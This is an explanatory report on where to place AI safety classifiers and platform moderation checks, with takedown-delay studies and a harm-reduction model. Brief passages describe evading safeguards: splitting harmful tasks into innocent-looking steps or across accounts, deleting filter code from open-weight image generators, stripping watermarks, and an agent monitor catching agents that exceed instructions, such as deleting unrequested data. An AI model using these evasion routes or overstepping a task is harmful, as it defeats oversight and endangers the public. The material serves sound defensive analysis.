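# Where to place automated safety checks around a deployed AI model

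## The three stages and what a check can see at each

Companies that deploy AI models train them to refuse harmful requests and add automated safety checks because the training sometimes fails. Most of these checks are classifiers, which are programs that score how likely content is to break a rule. Whoever runs a classifier decides what happens to content with a high score. The same classifier could read a user's request, the model's answer, a post on a social network or a web page opening on a child's tablet. Where it is placed affects how much harm it prevents and how much ordinary use it disrupts.

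Checks can be placed at three stages. The generation stage runs from the user's prompt until the model's output reaches that user, and also includes the provider's later review of accounts. The distribution stage covers how an output reaches other people through a platform, from upload to ranking and takedown. At the consumption stage, a person, a device or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads, views or acts on the content. Different parties usually control these stages, and they hold different evidence. A chatbot's provider has the request, a social network has the audience's complaints, and a filter on a tablet can take into account that its user is nine years old.

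### A private answer and a public image

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a method of growing a toxin. A check can read the prompt before the model writes anything. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page. They also cover whatever else the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can set off a block. (When the model fetches a web page, the classifier is working at the consumption stage of that page and the generation stage of the answer. The stages describe an item's path, and one program can stand on two paths.)

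The next chance to run a check comes while the model is computing. Its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces as it processes text, can carry signs of what it is about to write. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. OpenAI applies such classifiers to higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. According to the model's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a suspicious pattern pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The stream then resumes or ends.

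OpenAI also scans the messages in all conversations in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines only these. This arrangement is called a cascade. A check that needs little compute runs on everything, and one that needs more runs only on what the first check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object-detection system by Viola and Jones, whose first layer needed little compute and rejected most of the negative examples.

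After the answer has gone out, the provider can still review the account. Intent tends to show at this stage, because a careful user can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that people can get past classifiers built on prompted language models by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or distributing it across accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one countermeasure, in which the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level signs of trouble, such as an automated influence operation.

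The toxin answer, like many private answers, never passes through a distribution stage. The user reads it and perhaps copies it into a notebook, but nobody uploads it, so no platform can rank it or take it down. The only person at the consumption stage is the one who wanted the answer.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a realistic photograph of a politician under arrest, meaning to post it as news. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists a check on the request, another on any text and pictures fed into the generator, and a third on the finished image before the user sees it. The check on the finished image has better evidence than the check on the request. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) gave the example of "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", a prompt that contains no violent words but produces a violent picture.

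OpenAI's own test supports the same conclusion. The company wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures in the model's standard mode. An automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3% of those 685, and the prompt check caught 77.2%. The prompt check was still useful because it caught another 8.8% of them that the image check missed. Together, the two checks stopped all but 27. The prompts were deliberately hostile, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday traffic.

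OpenAI also attaches an invisible watermark to each picture, along with a record of its origin in an industry format called C2PA. These can help other people work out later where a picture came from, but they don't stop anything at generation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) caution in *Second Key Update* that fairly simple manipulation can remove or forge such signals.

The platform can first check the picture when the user posts it. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. It works well for old material but poorly for new pictures, so the platform also needs a classifier that can score new content. If the post goes up, the ranking system can limit its reach. Anderljung and Hazell cite Facebook's 2018 change to demote posts that came close to breaking its rules. Later the platform can take the post down, perhaps after users report it. The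 time from publication to removal is the takedown delay. Finally, a label, a device filter or their own scepticism may protect readers.

| Checkpoint | Who controls it | Evidence | Items to check | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Model provider | Request, earlier conversation, attached files | Every request | Refuse, add instructions to the model, switch to another model |
| Activations | Model provider | The model's internal state as it works | Every request in the uses covered | Pause the output, call a costlier check |
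| Output stream or finished image | Model provider | The output, together with the request | Every output | Stop partway, withhold |
| Account review | Model provider | One user's behaviour over many conversations | Accounts with warning signs | Warn, restrict, ban |
| Upload | Platform | File, caption, posting account, any watermark | Everything users post, whatever its source | Hold, reject, label |
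| Ranking | Platform | The same, plus early audience reactions | Posts that compete for a place in feeds | Reduce reach |
| Takedown | Platform | User reports, spread, surrounding discussion | Reported or flagged posts | Remove, penalise the account |
| Device or reader | Device owner, parent, employer or reader | What is on the screen and who is looking | What one person or agent opens | Blur, warn, block, disregard |

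The content to be checked differs between stages in kind as well as volume. Anthropic writes that classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalising harmless content. A platform never receives most of a given model's output, but its queue also holds output from other models, mixed with what people made themselves. The platform also can't see the prompt. A satirist and a propagandist may upload the same picture, and the platform has to use the caption, the account and the replies to tell them apart.

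Some of the actions are milder than a refusal. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable, Anthropic has a less capable model answer instead and tells the user about the switch. For suspected spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply.

All of the provider's checkpoints depend on the provider running the model. If the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are free to download, users can run the model on their own machines without the checks. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. When someone makes a picture that way, upload may be the first point at which anyone else can check it.

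### Holding content and checking it afterwards

Some checks hold content back until they finish. OpenAI's check on finished images does this, and the delay probably matters little because the user is already waiting for the picture. Holding back text is more awkward because chatbots display it as they write it. Checking each complete answer before showing it would make every user wait to catch the few harmful ones. One compromise is to pause the stream only when something looks suspicious. Another is to stop the reply midway, as Anthropic sometimes does, which leaves the user with the first part.

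Other checks run during the activity or after it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions during a task, looking for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause the task, and in ChatGPT the user may then be able to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. Taking down published content has the same weakness, because more people can see the content before it is removed.

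Late checks can be slow, which leaves time for human review, and they can use evidence that did not exist earlier. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping logs on these grounds, since a developer can search them later for patterns that real-time checks missed. Keeping logs reduces privacy, however, because someone has to store the conversations.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A check acts when a classifier's score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also causes more false positives, in which the check wrongly acts on acceptable content. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

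Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model for everything else. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches fell by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Raising the threshold of an unchanged classifier reduces false positives but increases misses, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally fires on harmful requests, but gives no figure.

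People often confuse a check's false-positive rate, the share of acceptable content it wrongly flags, with its precision, the share of flagged content that is harmful. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all content that is harmful. When harmful content is rare, a check with a tiny false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of what it flags, because there is so much more acceptable content. The same classifier at the same threshold can therefore have poor precision on all chatbot traffic and good precision on posts that users have already reported.

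Researchers who compare classifiers therefore try to hold one kind of error fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an evaluation of defences for Claude, set each system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through. A refusal rate of 0.1% is a small burden on the typical user, but without the base rate, we can't tell how many of the refusals were deserved.

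### Harm from one recipient and harm from many

The toxin answer causes single-recipient harm, which needs only one person to have the output, while the arrest picture causes spreading harm, which grows with the number of people who see it. This difference matters more for where to place checks than any property of the classifier. A platform can prevent most of the damage from a fake photograph meant to mislead voters if it removes the photograph early enough, and how early depends on how fast posts gather views. The platform can't do the same for usable weapon instructions once someone able and willing to use them has read them.

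Harm that needs only one recipient may still take many answers to enable. OpenAI worries less about a single response slipping past one layer of its defences because it hypothesises that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, account review has some value even against single-recipient harm, since it can interrupt a project before the last step. The hypothesis looks weaker for a model that can do most of the steps itself. Some content also belongs in both categories. A fabricated sexual image injures the person it depicts as soon as one acquaintance sees it, and injures them further with each additional viewer.

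### Two schemes from 2023

Earlier work also sorted safeguards by stage. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which built on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021, matches each thing a propagandist needs to a stage for intervention: a capable model (model design and construction), access to it (model access), a means of spreading the text (content dissemination), and an audience that believes it (belief formation). The measures it collects include usage restrictions by AI providers, proof that a real person is behind an account, and media literacy campaigns. The stages depend on one another, since a social media company will struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model unless the developer helps to trace the text. The scheme closely fits propaganda, which has to spread, but the toxin user can skip the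 dissemination stage.

In Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain, which covers misuse in general, someone acquires the capability to do harm, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. Both schemes start before the generation stage, with the building of the model, and the Misuse Chain also continues past consumption to punishment and policy changes. A more recent division by Bengio and colleagues likewise starts with training and ends with the resilience of society at large.

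The lasting contribution of the Misuse Chain is its argument for intervening later. Anderljung and Hazell expected later interventions to target misuse more precisely, because more is known by then, including what the person produced and what they did with it. A model's developer often cannot tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. They allowed for exceptions where the harm is very large or later measures do not work. For fake images, they suggested that generators add watermarks so that platforms could label or remove the pictures. But they thought the harm from toxins would be too hard to contain afterwards, so they favoured filters on the model's output, with an approval process for researchers who had a legitimate need.

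## How many people see harmful content before it is removed

Removing a post can limit the harm from its spread only if most of its audience has not seen it yet. Platforms seldom publish how many people saw a particular post before it was removed, so it is hard to establish whether removal usually happens early enough. Some researchers instead count views, which include repeat views by the same person. Others count engagement (reactions such as likes, plus shares and comments) or measure only how long removal took. None of the main studies separates AI-generated posts from other posts.

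### How fast a post finds its audience

Twitter began showing view counts on all tweets in December 2022. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, used these counts to time how tweets spread. On 6 January 2023, they collected every original tweet posted during one second of each of ten random minutes, then fetched the tweets' view counts 99 times over about half an hour. Views per second peaked, on average, 72 seconds after posting.

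Half an hour was too short to measure the half-life, the time a tweet takes to get half of its views. So the researchers followed about 5,000 more tweets for eleven hours and checked them again after 24 hours. The median tweet reached half of its 24-hour total in 79.5 minutes. The mean was higher, at 131.6 minutes, because some tweets took much longer.

The median tweet in the first batch, though, had just seven views after half an hour, and only about one in 200 had more than 1,000. The calculation of the 72-second peak gave every tweet equal weight, whatever its audience. The harmful posts that matter most are the rare ones that reach a large audience, and those may keep gathering views for longer. The 24-hour total isn't quite final, since views rose by more than a tenth between the first day and the third for about a third of tweets. The study also excluded tweets that disappeared during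 the first collection, which could well include the ones a moderator would care about.

Facebook posts seem to spread somewhat more slowly. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) studied public Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They tracked over 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, and 83.5% of engagement arrived within 48 hours.

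In the same data, the most popular 1% of posts drew 58% of all engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian. If harmful posts follow the same pattern, a platform could prevent around half of the engagement with them by acting on a very small number. It would have to identify those posts within an hour or two, before they were popular enough to stand out.

### What removal prevented on Facebook

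To judge a takedown, we need to know what would have happened without it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Ian Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) estimated this for Facebook. (This is not the Goldstein of the propaganda scheme described earlier.) Goldstein and colleagues reused a collection of about two million public posts that 2,551 US news sources published between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021. The original collectors had recorded each post's engagement daily for at least two weeks. In September 2021, Goldstein and colleagues checked which posts still existed and found that 10,811 were gone.

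Their measure, prevented engagement, is the engagement a post would probably have received after it disappeared. To estimate it, they calculated the average engagement that surviving posts on the same page gained in each interval after publication. A post's prevented engagement is the sum of those averages over every interval after it was last seen. For example, if a page's posts usually collect 1,000 interactions, 800 of them in the first 21 hours, a post last seen at hour 21 has 200 prevented interactions. They used a separate engagement curve for viral posts, defined as those with at least 14,600 interactions, because viral posts keep gaining engagement for longer.

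The researchers tested the method on 10,000 posts that had not been removed. They simulated deleting the posts at times typical of real removals, then compared the forecasts with what the posts had actually collected. The combined forecasts were within 3.2% of the true total for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones. The test can't show whether removed posts resemble those left up. If rule-breaking posts draw a stronger reaction than a page's usual posts, the method understates what their removal prevented.

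In the three weeks before 4 January, which the researchers treated as normal times, 3,843 posts disappeared, after a median of 21 hours. Posts attract most of their engagement early, however. Posts in general received 90% of it within 30 hours, and most ordinary posts received at least 80% within one day. The removals prevented an estimated 21.2% of the engagement that the posts would otherwise have attracted, or about a million interactions.

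Of the 3,843 posts, 61 were viral, and they accounted for 44.8% of the engagement that the removed posts had already received. They also stayed up slightly longer, with a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the median removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 interactions, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post. Speeding up a queue that reviews posts in order of arrival would therefore mostly hasten the removal of posts that hardly anyone is looking at.

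The study also examined removals during a harder period, around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. From 4 to 11 January, removals were about as fast as before and prevented a similar share of engagement, 25.8%. On 11 January Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of those who denied the election result. Over the next four days many older posts disappeared, nearly half of them more than 30 hours after publication. Those late removals prevented only 0.60% of predicted engagement. Removing a week-old post may still be useful, for instance because later readers can no longer refer to it, but its first audience has already seen it.

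Nobody outside Facebook could see who had removed these posts, and a page's owner might have deleted a post or made it private. Goldstein and colleagues think Facebook was responsible for most of the removals, and their circumstantial evidence is fairly good. The pace of removals dropped sharply at 30 hours across many pages, which suggests a single process. Pages known for misinformation lost more of their content. The researchers also found one charity that confirmed deleting its own posts, which were notices about missing children that it takes down once the children are found. Its posts had lasted a median of 2.4 days, compared with 0.9 days for all the removed posts.

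The estimate has errors in both directions. The original collectors checked each post only once a day, so a post might have stayed up for up to 24 hours after its last sighting, and the true prevented share could be lower than 21.2%. The collection also often missed posts that disappeared within hours, and it included nothing that Facebook blocked before publication. Facebook claimed at the time to delete up to 90% of violations before anyone was likely to have seen them. The 21.2% therefore describes the posts that got past the fastest checks, not Facebook's moderation as a whole.

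Edelson and colleagues later repeated the study with better timing. They revisited English-language pages every six hours and other pages every two hours, and used a machine-learning model to predict engagement. Removals prevented 24–30% of the predicted engagement, close to the earlier result despite different languages, a calmer period and a wider range of pages. The two studies share three authors and much of their approach, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first. Northeastern University also reports that most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, and Facebook might handle a fabricated news photograph quite differently.

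### Content that few people see, and the exceptions

YouTube publishes some of the data that the Facebook researchers lacked. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, 54.88% of the videos that YouTube removed in one quarter, apparently the last of 2024, had no views, and another 25.33% had between one and ten. Checks at or soon after upload evidently catch a large part of what YouTube removes.

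The problem looks worse when measured by views instead of videos. In the report, 1.27% of removed videos had more than 10,000 views. YouTube removed 9.46 million individual videos that quarter, so about 120,000 of them passed that mark, with at least 1.2 billion views in total. Videos with 100 views or fewer made up nearly 90% of removals but had at most about 114 million views in total. Halving the number of videos that get past the upload check would therefore do little good if the additional videos caught were ones few people would have watched.

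Google also estimates the share of YouTube views that go to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam, by having reviewers check the videos in a random sample of views. The share was 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, or roughly one view in 1,200, down from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017. This base rate is a more useful measure of exposure than the number of removals because it counts views and includes harmful videos that YouTube had not yet found. However, reviewers can misjudge videos, and YouTube itself defines what counts as a violation.

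TikTok's most recent figures cover the first quarter of 2026, when it removed 184 million videos worldwide, about 0.5% of uploads, according to IT-Online. Automated systems found and removed 178 million of them. ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* puts the global share removed within 24 hours at 94.4%. If that share applies to all 184 million, about ten million stayed up for more than a day.

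A 24-hour target is also loose. At the pace of the median tweet, a post removed in its twenty-third hour has already had nearly all of its first day's views, but it would still count towards the 94.4%. TikTok videos may well spread at a different pace, but the company's figure doesn't measure how many people watched each video before it was removed.

### Illegal posts that stay up for weeks

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database each time they restrict content, including when the content was published and when they made the decision. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the delays on each of five platforms, using the 2024 statements in which a platform explicitly described the content as illegal. The fitted mean delay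 was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

These means are, if anything, too low, because the curve gives little weight to the posts that lasted longest. They also combine very different kinds of material. Copyright complaints account for 375,531 of YouTube's 408,400 statements and had a mean delay of 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech, so YouTube's overall mean is a poor guide to how long fake sexual images stay up. TikTok took about 10 days to remove hate speech, 6 days for intimate images shared without consent and 1 day for child endangerment.

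TikTok's mean of 6 days and its claim to remove 94.4% of videos within 24 hours can both be true. The audit covers about 90,000 TikTok statements, a tiny fraction of what the company removes. Platforms classify more than 99% of restricted content as breaking their own rules, whether or not it is also illegal. The posts that a platform labels illegal are probably harder cases than average, including many that its automated checks missed.

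To find out what such delays mean for an audience, Truong and colleagues built a simulated social network. It works as follows.

1. The network has 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, taken from real Twitter data.
2. At each step an account may post a new message, reshare one from its feed, or do nothing. It favours messages that are appealing, recent and popular. Most accounts are quiet and a few are hyperactive.
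3. On average, 1% of new messages are illegal, and a tenth of the accounts produce most of them.
4. Every illegal message has the same chance of removal at each step, 1 − e^(−1/τ), where τ is the mean takedown delay. Removal deletes the message from all feeds at once.
5. The run continues until the illegal share of people's feeds settles down. For each value of τ, the researchers averaged 70 runs and compared them with 70 runs without any removal.

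The study measured prevalence (the average share of a feed that is illegal), impressions (the number of times users see illegal messages) and reach (the number of different users who see at least one). It is the only study discussed here that counts people, though the people are simulated.

When the mean delay was under nine hours, removal cut prevalence, reach and impressions by roughly 95–100%. When it was one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. The effect on prevalence faded more gradually and became negligible at a mean delay of about 46 days. Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all had longer fitted mean delays, so in the simulation their removals made no significant difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

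Some of the simulation's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that illegal messages are as appealing as any others and that users see only what the accounts they follow have shared. On a service like TikTok, which shows people many videos from strangers, a post might spread much faster. One step of the simulation also seems to represent a whole day, since the accounts' activity comes from daily averages and the delays are in days. If so, the simulation can't reproduce a tweet that gets half of its views in 80 minutes, and its results for delays of a few hours are not very reliable. The general pattern, in which the first hours and days of delay do the most harm, is more believable than any single percentage.

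### The time before anyone notices

When a post stays up for weeks, most of that time seems to pass before the platform knows about it, because platforms usually act within a day of being notified. Truong and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports, in which the median time from notification to action was under 24 hours in 2024. In reports filed in Germany and Austria for 2022, platforms said they had acted on 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of notification.

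A removal deadline that starts with a complaint doesn't limit how long a post stays up before anyone reports it. Germany's former 24-hour rule for obviously illegal content worked this way. If a post circulates unnoticed for 30 days and comes down one day after the first report, cutting the response time to twelve hours would shorten its time online from 31 days to 30.5. A classifier that checked the post at upload could eliminate nearly all of the delay if it recognised the content.

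The argument is an inference, because the database doesn't record when a platform detected a post. The two sets of figures also cover different content, and slow cases raise a mean much more than a median. Even so, these differences can't easily explain a gap between one day and several weeks. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add the time of detection to each statement, which would show whether the inference is correct.

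Other researchers have found reasons to distrust the dates. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found that X reported a delay of exactly zero throughout. Truong and colleagues left X out because its data looked suspicious. On Facebook, a distinct group of decisions came one month after publication, perhaps because the company reviewed old posts in batches. This group could help explain Facebook's fitted mean of 31 days, although Tessa and colleagues looked at every kind of decision and Truong and colleagues looked only at illegal content.

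The reports have not become much more reliable since. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the statements for the second half of 2025, after the European Commission had standardised the rules. X still reported handling almost everything on the day of publication and without automation, which they call implausible. Pinterest's median delay was 372 days. X labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, while TikTok never used that label, so nobody can yet use the database to measure how quickly platforms remove AI-generated content.

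### Reading the figures together

| Study | Content and period | Measure of audience | Takedown delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | Ordinary tweets, January 2023 | Views | Not studied | Half of the first day's views within 79.5 minutes (median) |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Posts by US news sources, December 2020 to January 2021 | Engagement | Median of 21 hours in normal times | Removal prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement |
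| Edelson and colleagues | Posts by news and entertainment pages, summer 2023 | Engagement | Varied by post | Removal prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement |
| Truong and colleagues | Posts labelled illegal, 2024, and a simulation | Simulated impressions and reach | Fitted means of 6 to 286 days | Removal after one day on average cut both by about 60% |

The second and fourth rows look inconsistent. Removal after about a day prevented a fifth of engagement on Facebook but more than half of the exposure in the simulation. Part of the difference arises because the simulation's one-day delay is a mean. Half of the illegal messages are removed within about 17 hours and more than a fifth within six, and those early removals prevent much of the exposure. The simulated messages probably also spread too slowly. Engagement is also only a proxy for exposure, since many people look at a post without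 reacting to it, perhaps earlier or later than those who react.

For a post that spreads like news, the Facebook estimates are the better guide because they are based on how real audiences behaved. By these estimates, if a takedown takes most of a day, most of the audience will usually have seen the post already. The estimates can't be used to judge how much exposure a one-hour process would prevent, because hardly any posts in the first study were removed that fast and remained observable.

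Another reason for caution is that the measurements are old. Pfeffer and colleagues timed tweets on a single day, before Twitter became X, and the first Facebook study covers a period nearly six years ago, when the company was in a political crisis. Meta, which owns Facebook, has since replaced its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. A change to a platform's ranking system can suddenly alter the half-life of its posts, so a platform should measure the half-life of its own posts before deciding where to put a check.

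## Calculating what an earlier check saves

Studies of past takedowns measure the effect of removing content at the speed the platform achieved. Deciding where to place a check also requires knowing what faster removal would have achieved. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) offers a model for calculating this. In the model, a harmful post draws further harmful posts, which draw more in turn. Removing a post early prevents the posts it would have drawn later, along with all the posts those would have led to.

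### The formula

Potential harm (n∗) is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly produces if nobody removes it. It is analogous to the basic reproduction number of an infectious disease. Reaction time (Δ) is another name for the takedown delay. The half-life in this model is the time a post takes to produce half of its direct offspring, so it is based on replies and reposts rather than views.

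Each post, including the original, produces n∗ more posts on average. If n∗ is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the original, is 1 + n∗ + n∗² + … = 1/(1 − n∗).

Now suppose the platform removes every harmful post in the chain when that post reaches age Δ. Each one has time to produce only n∗Δ direct offspring (a single symbol, not a product), and the expected total falls to 1/(1 − n∗Δ). Harm reduction is the proportion by which the total falls:

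harm reduction = 1 − (1 − n∗)/(1 − n∗Δ) = (n∗ − n∗Δ)/(1 − n∗Δ)

Finding n∗Δ requires an assumption about how attention fades. Schneider and Rizoiu use a power law, in which a post of age t produces offspring at a rate proportional to (t + c)^−(1 + θ). The constant c is the short wait before users react, which they set at 30 seconds. The memory parameter, θ, is higher when users forget a post faster. Adding up the offspring produced before Δ gives:

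n∗Δ = n∗ × [1 − (c/(c + Δ))^θ]

The half-life is then c × (2^(1/θ) − 1).

### Two hashtags

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. They collected 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which often accompanies climate change denial, and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the median n∗ was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes.

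With c at half a minute, that half-life implies a θ of about 0.25. After 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, (c/(c + Δ))^θ is about 0.136, so a post still has 13.6% of its direct offspring to come. Removing each post at that point lowers its expected direct offspring from 0.75 to 0.65, which reduces the expected total per original from 4 posts to 2.8.

The table repeats this calculation for other delays. Schneider and Rizoiu report a 29.18% harm reduction for a 24-hour delay, very close to the figure here. The other rows are new calculations from their formula, except the last, which follows from there being no post.

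| When the platform removes each harmful post | Direct offspring per post | Expected total per original | Harm reduction | Offspring avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| After 7 days | 0.69 | 3.2 | 20% | 27% |
| After 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% | 39% |
| After 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% | 63% |
| After 10 minutes | 0.40 | 1.7 | 58% | 78% |
| At the moment of posting | 0 | 1.0 | 75% | 100% |
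| Before publication | None | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns differ because the formula counts the original post and the final column leaves it out. Schneider and Rizoiu describe harm reduction as the percentage of harmful offspring avoided, but under the formula even instant removal scores only 75%, because removal can't undo the original post.

Tweets with #americafirst were less contagious, with a median n∗ of 0.44, but had a longer half-life of 13.97 minutes. Without removal, each original tweet leads to an expected total of 1.8 posts. Removal at 24 hours lowers that to 1.55, which reduces harm by about 13%. According to Schneider and Rizoiu, the platform would have to act within 2.22 hours to reach 20%. For #climatescam, the formula gives a deadline of about a week.

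### Why late removal still helps with contagious posts

A platform can take longer to remove posts on the more contagious topic because each removal prevents more posts later in the chain. Removal at 24 hours prevents a similar number of direct offspring per post for both hashtags, about 0.10 for #climatescam and 0.09 for #americafirst. But each prevented post would have had descendants, and a #climatescam post has far more of them. By the fifth generation, removal at 24 hours has cut the expected number of #climatescam posts from 0.24 to 0.11. Over the whole chain, it prevents 1.2 posts per original for #climatescam and only 0.2 for #americafirst. In an article republished by the media-law blog Inforrm, the two researchers describe this as breaking the word-of-mouth cycle.

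A large percentage reduction can still leave a lot of harm. For a topic with an n∗ of 0.9 and the same half-life as #climatescam, removal at 24 hours cuts the expected total by 55%, from 10 posts to 4.5. That is still more than #climatescam produces with no removal. Removal at ten minutes would prevent more, leaving 1.9 posts.

Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that human flaggers, whose time is limited, concentrate on content with an n∗ above 0.8, where they expect a 24-hour removal to avoid more than half of the harm. That estimate looks slightly high. At the #climatescam half-life, an n∗ of 0.8 gives a reduction of 35%, and reaching half requires an n∗ of about 0.88. An n∗ of 0.8 is about enough at 25.8 minutes, the mean half-life across the two topics.

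### Counting views instead of posts

The model counts a post that ten people saw the same as one that a million saw. It lets accounts with more followers produce more offspring, but then averages over all accounts. It also counts a post removed at the moment of publication as one unit of harm, though nobody has read it. The difference between 1.0 and 0 in the last two rows of the table therefore comes mostly from this counting rule.

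A rough conversion to views is possible. If every view has the same chance of leading to another harmful post, views rise and fall in proportion to offspring, and the final column of the table also gives the share of views avoided. On that assumption, removal at 24 hours prevents 39% of the views of the whole chain. (The Facebook estimate of about a fifth covered only the removed posts' own engagement, so it is closer in kind to the 13.6% that a single post still has to come.)

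The same conversion lets us compare delayed removal with an imperfect check at upload. Removing every harmful post after 24 hours reduces each post's audience by 13.6%. An upload check that blocked a random 13.6% of harmful posts and never removed the rest would reduce the chain's total views by the same amount. It would have to block 30% to match removing every harmful post after one hour, and 47% to match removing them after ten minutes. So a rather poor classifier at upload can prevent as many views as a process that removes every harmful post but takes a day. The comparison fails if the classifier mainly catches posts that few people would have seen, which YouTube's figures suggest can happen.

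Some models count views directly. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2022) models each view of a Facebook post as an event that can trigger more views. Its long-run multiplier has the same form, 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the average number of further views that one view triggers. One purpose of the model was to help reviewers prioritize the posts about to gain the most views. With such a forecast, a platform could estimate how many views a faster check would prevent, without first estimating reposts.

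### What the result depends on

The 29% reduction assumes that the platform finds and removes every harmful descendant at the same age as the original. If it removes only the original after 24 hours, the expected total is 1 + 0.65 × 4, or about 3.6 posts, and the reduction drops to 10%. With removal at ten minutes, the reduction drops from 58% to 35%. Platforms that fail to recognise edited copies will get reductions between these figures.

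The assumption can also be too pessimistic, because a platform that has identified one post can often recognise exact copies immediately instead of leaving each one up for another 24 hours. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated a more drastic rule that stops all posting on a story at once. They used a different model, fitted to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. Stopping a story 30 minutes after a burst of activity began reduced the number of posts by 93.8%, and stopping it after four hours reduced them by 55.6%. For #climatescam, Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives reductions of 52% and 39% at those delays. Much of the gap probably comes from the removal rule, since a topic-wide stop leaves no descendant posts to find and remove, though it also silences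 people who are correcting the story. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found much smaller effects when the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories.

A less visible problem is that n∗ is supposed to count harmful offspring, but Schneider and Rizoiu estimated it from all tweets with the hashtag, assuming that harmful and harmless ones spread alike. A repost of a false claim is usually harmful, but a reply that debunks it isn't. If only half the offspring were harmful, n∗ would be 0.375, and removal at 24 hours would reduce harm by about 8%.

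The assumption that attention decays as a power law matters most when removal is slow. If attention to #climatescam posts instead halved every 7.48 minutes (exponential decay), removal at ten minutes would still reduce harm by 54%, close to the 58% in the table. Removal at one hour would reduce harm by only 1%, and removal at 24 hours by practically nothing, because almost all the offspring would already exist. The calculated value of a ten-minute check is therefore fairly reliable, but that of a 24-hour check depends on how much attention arrives very late.

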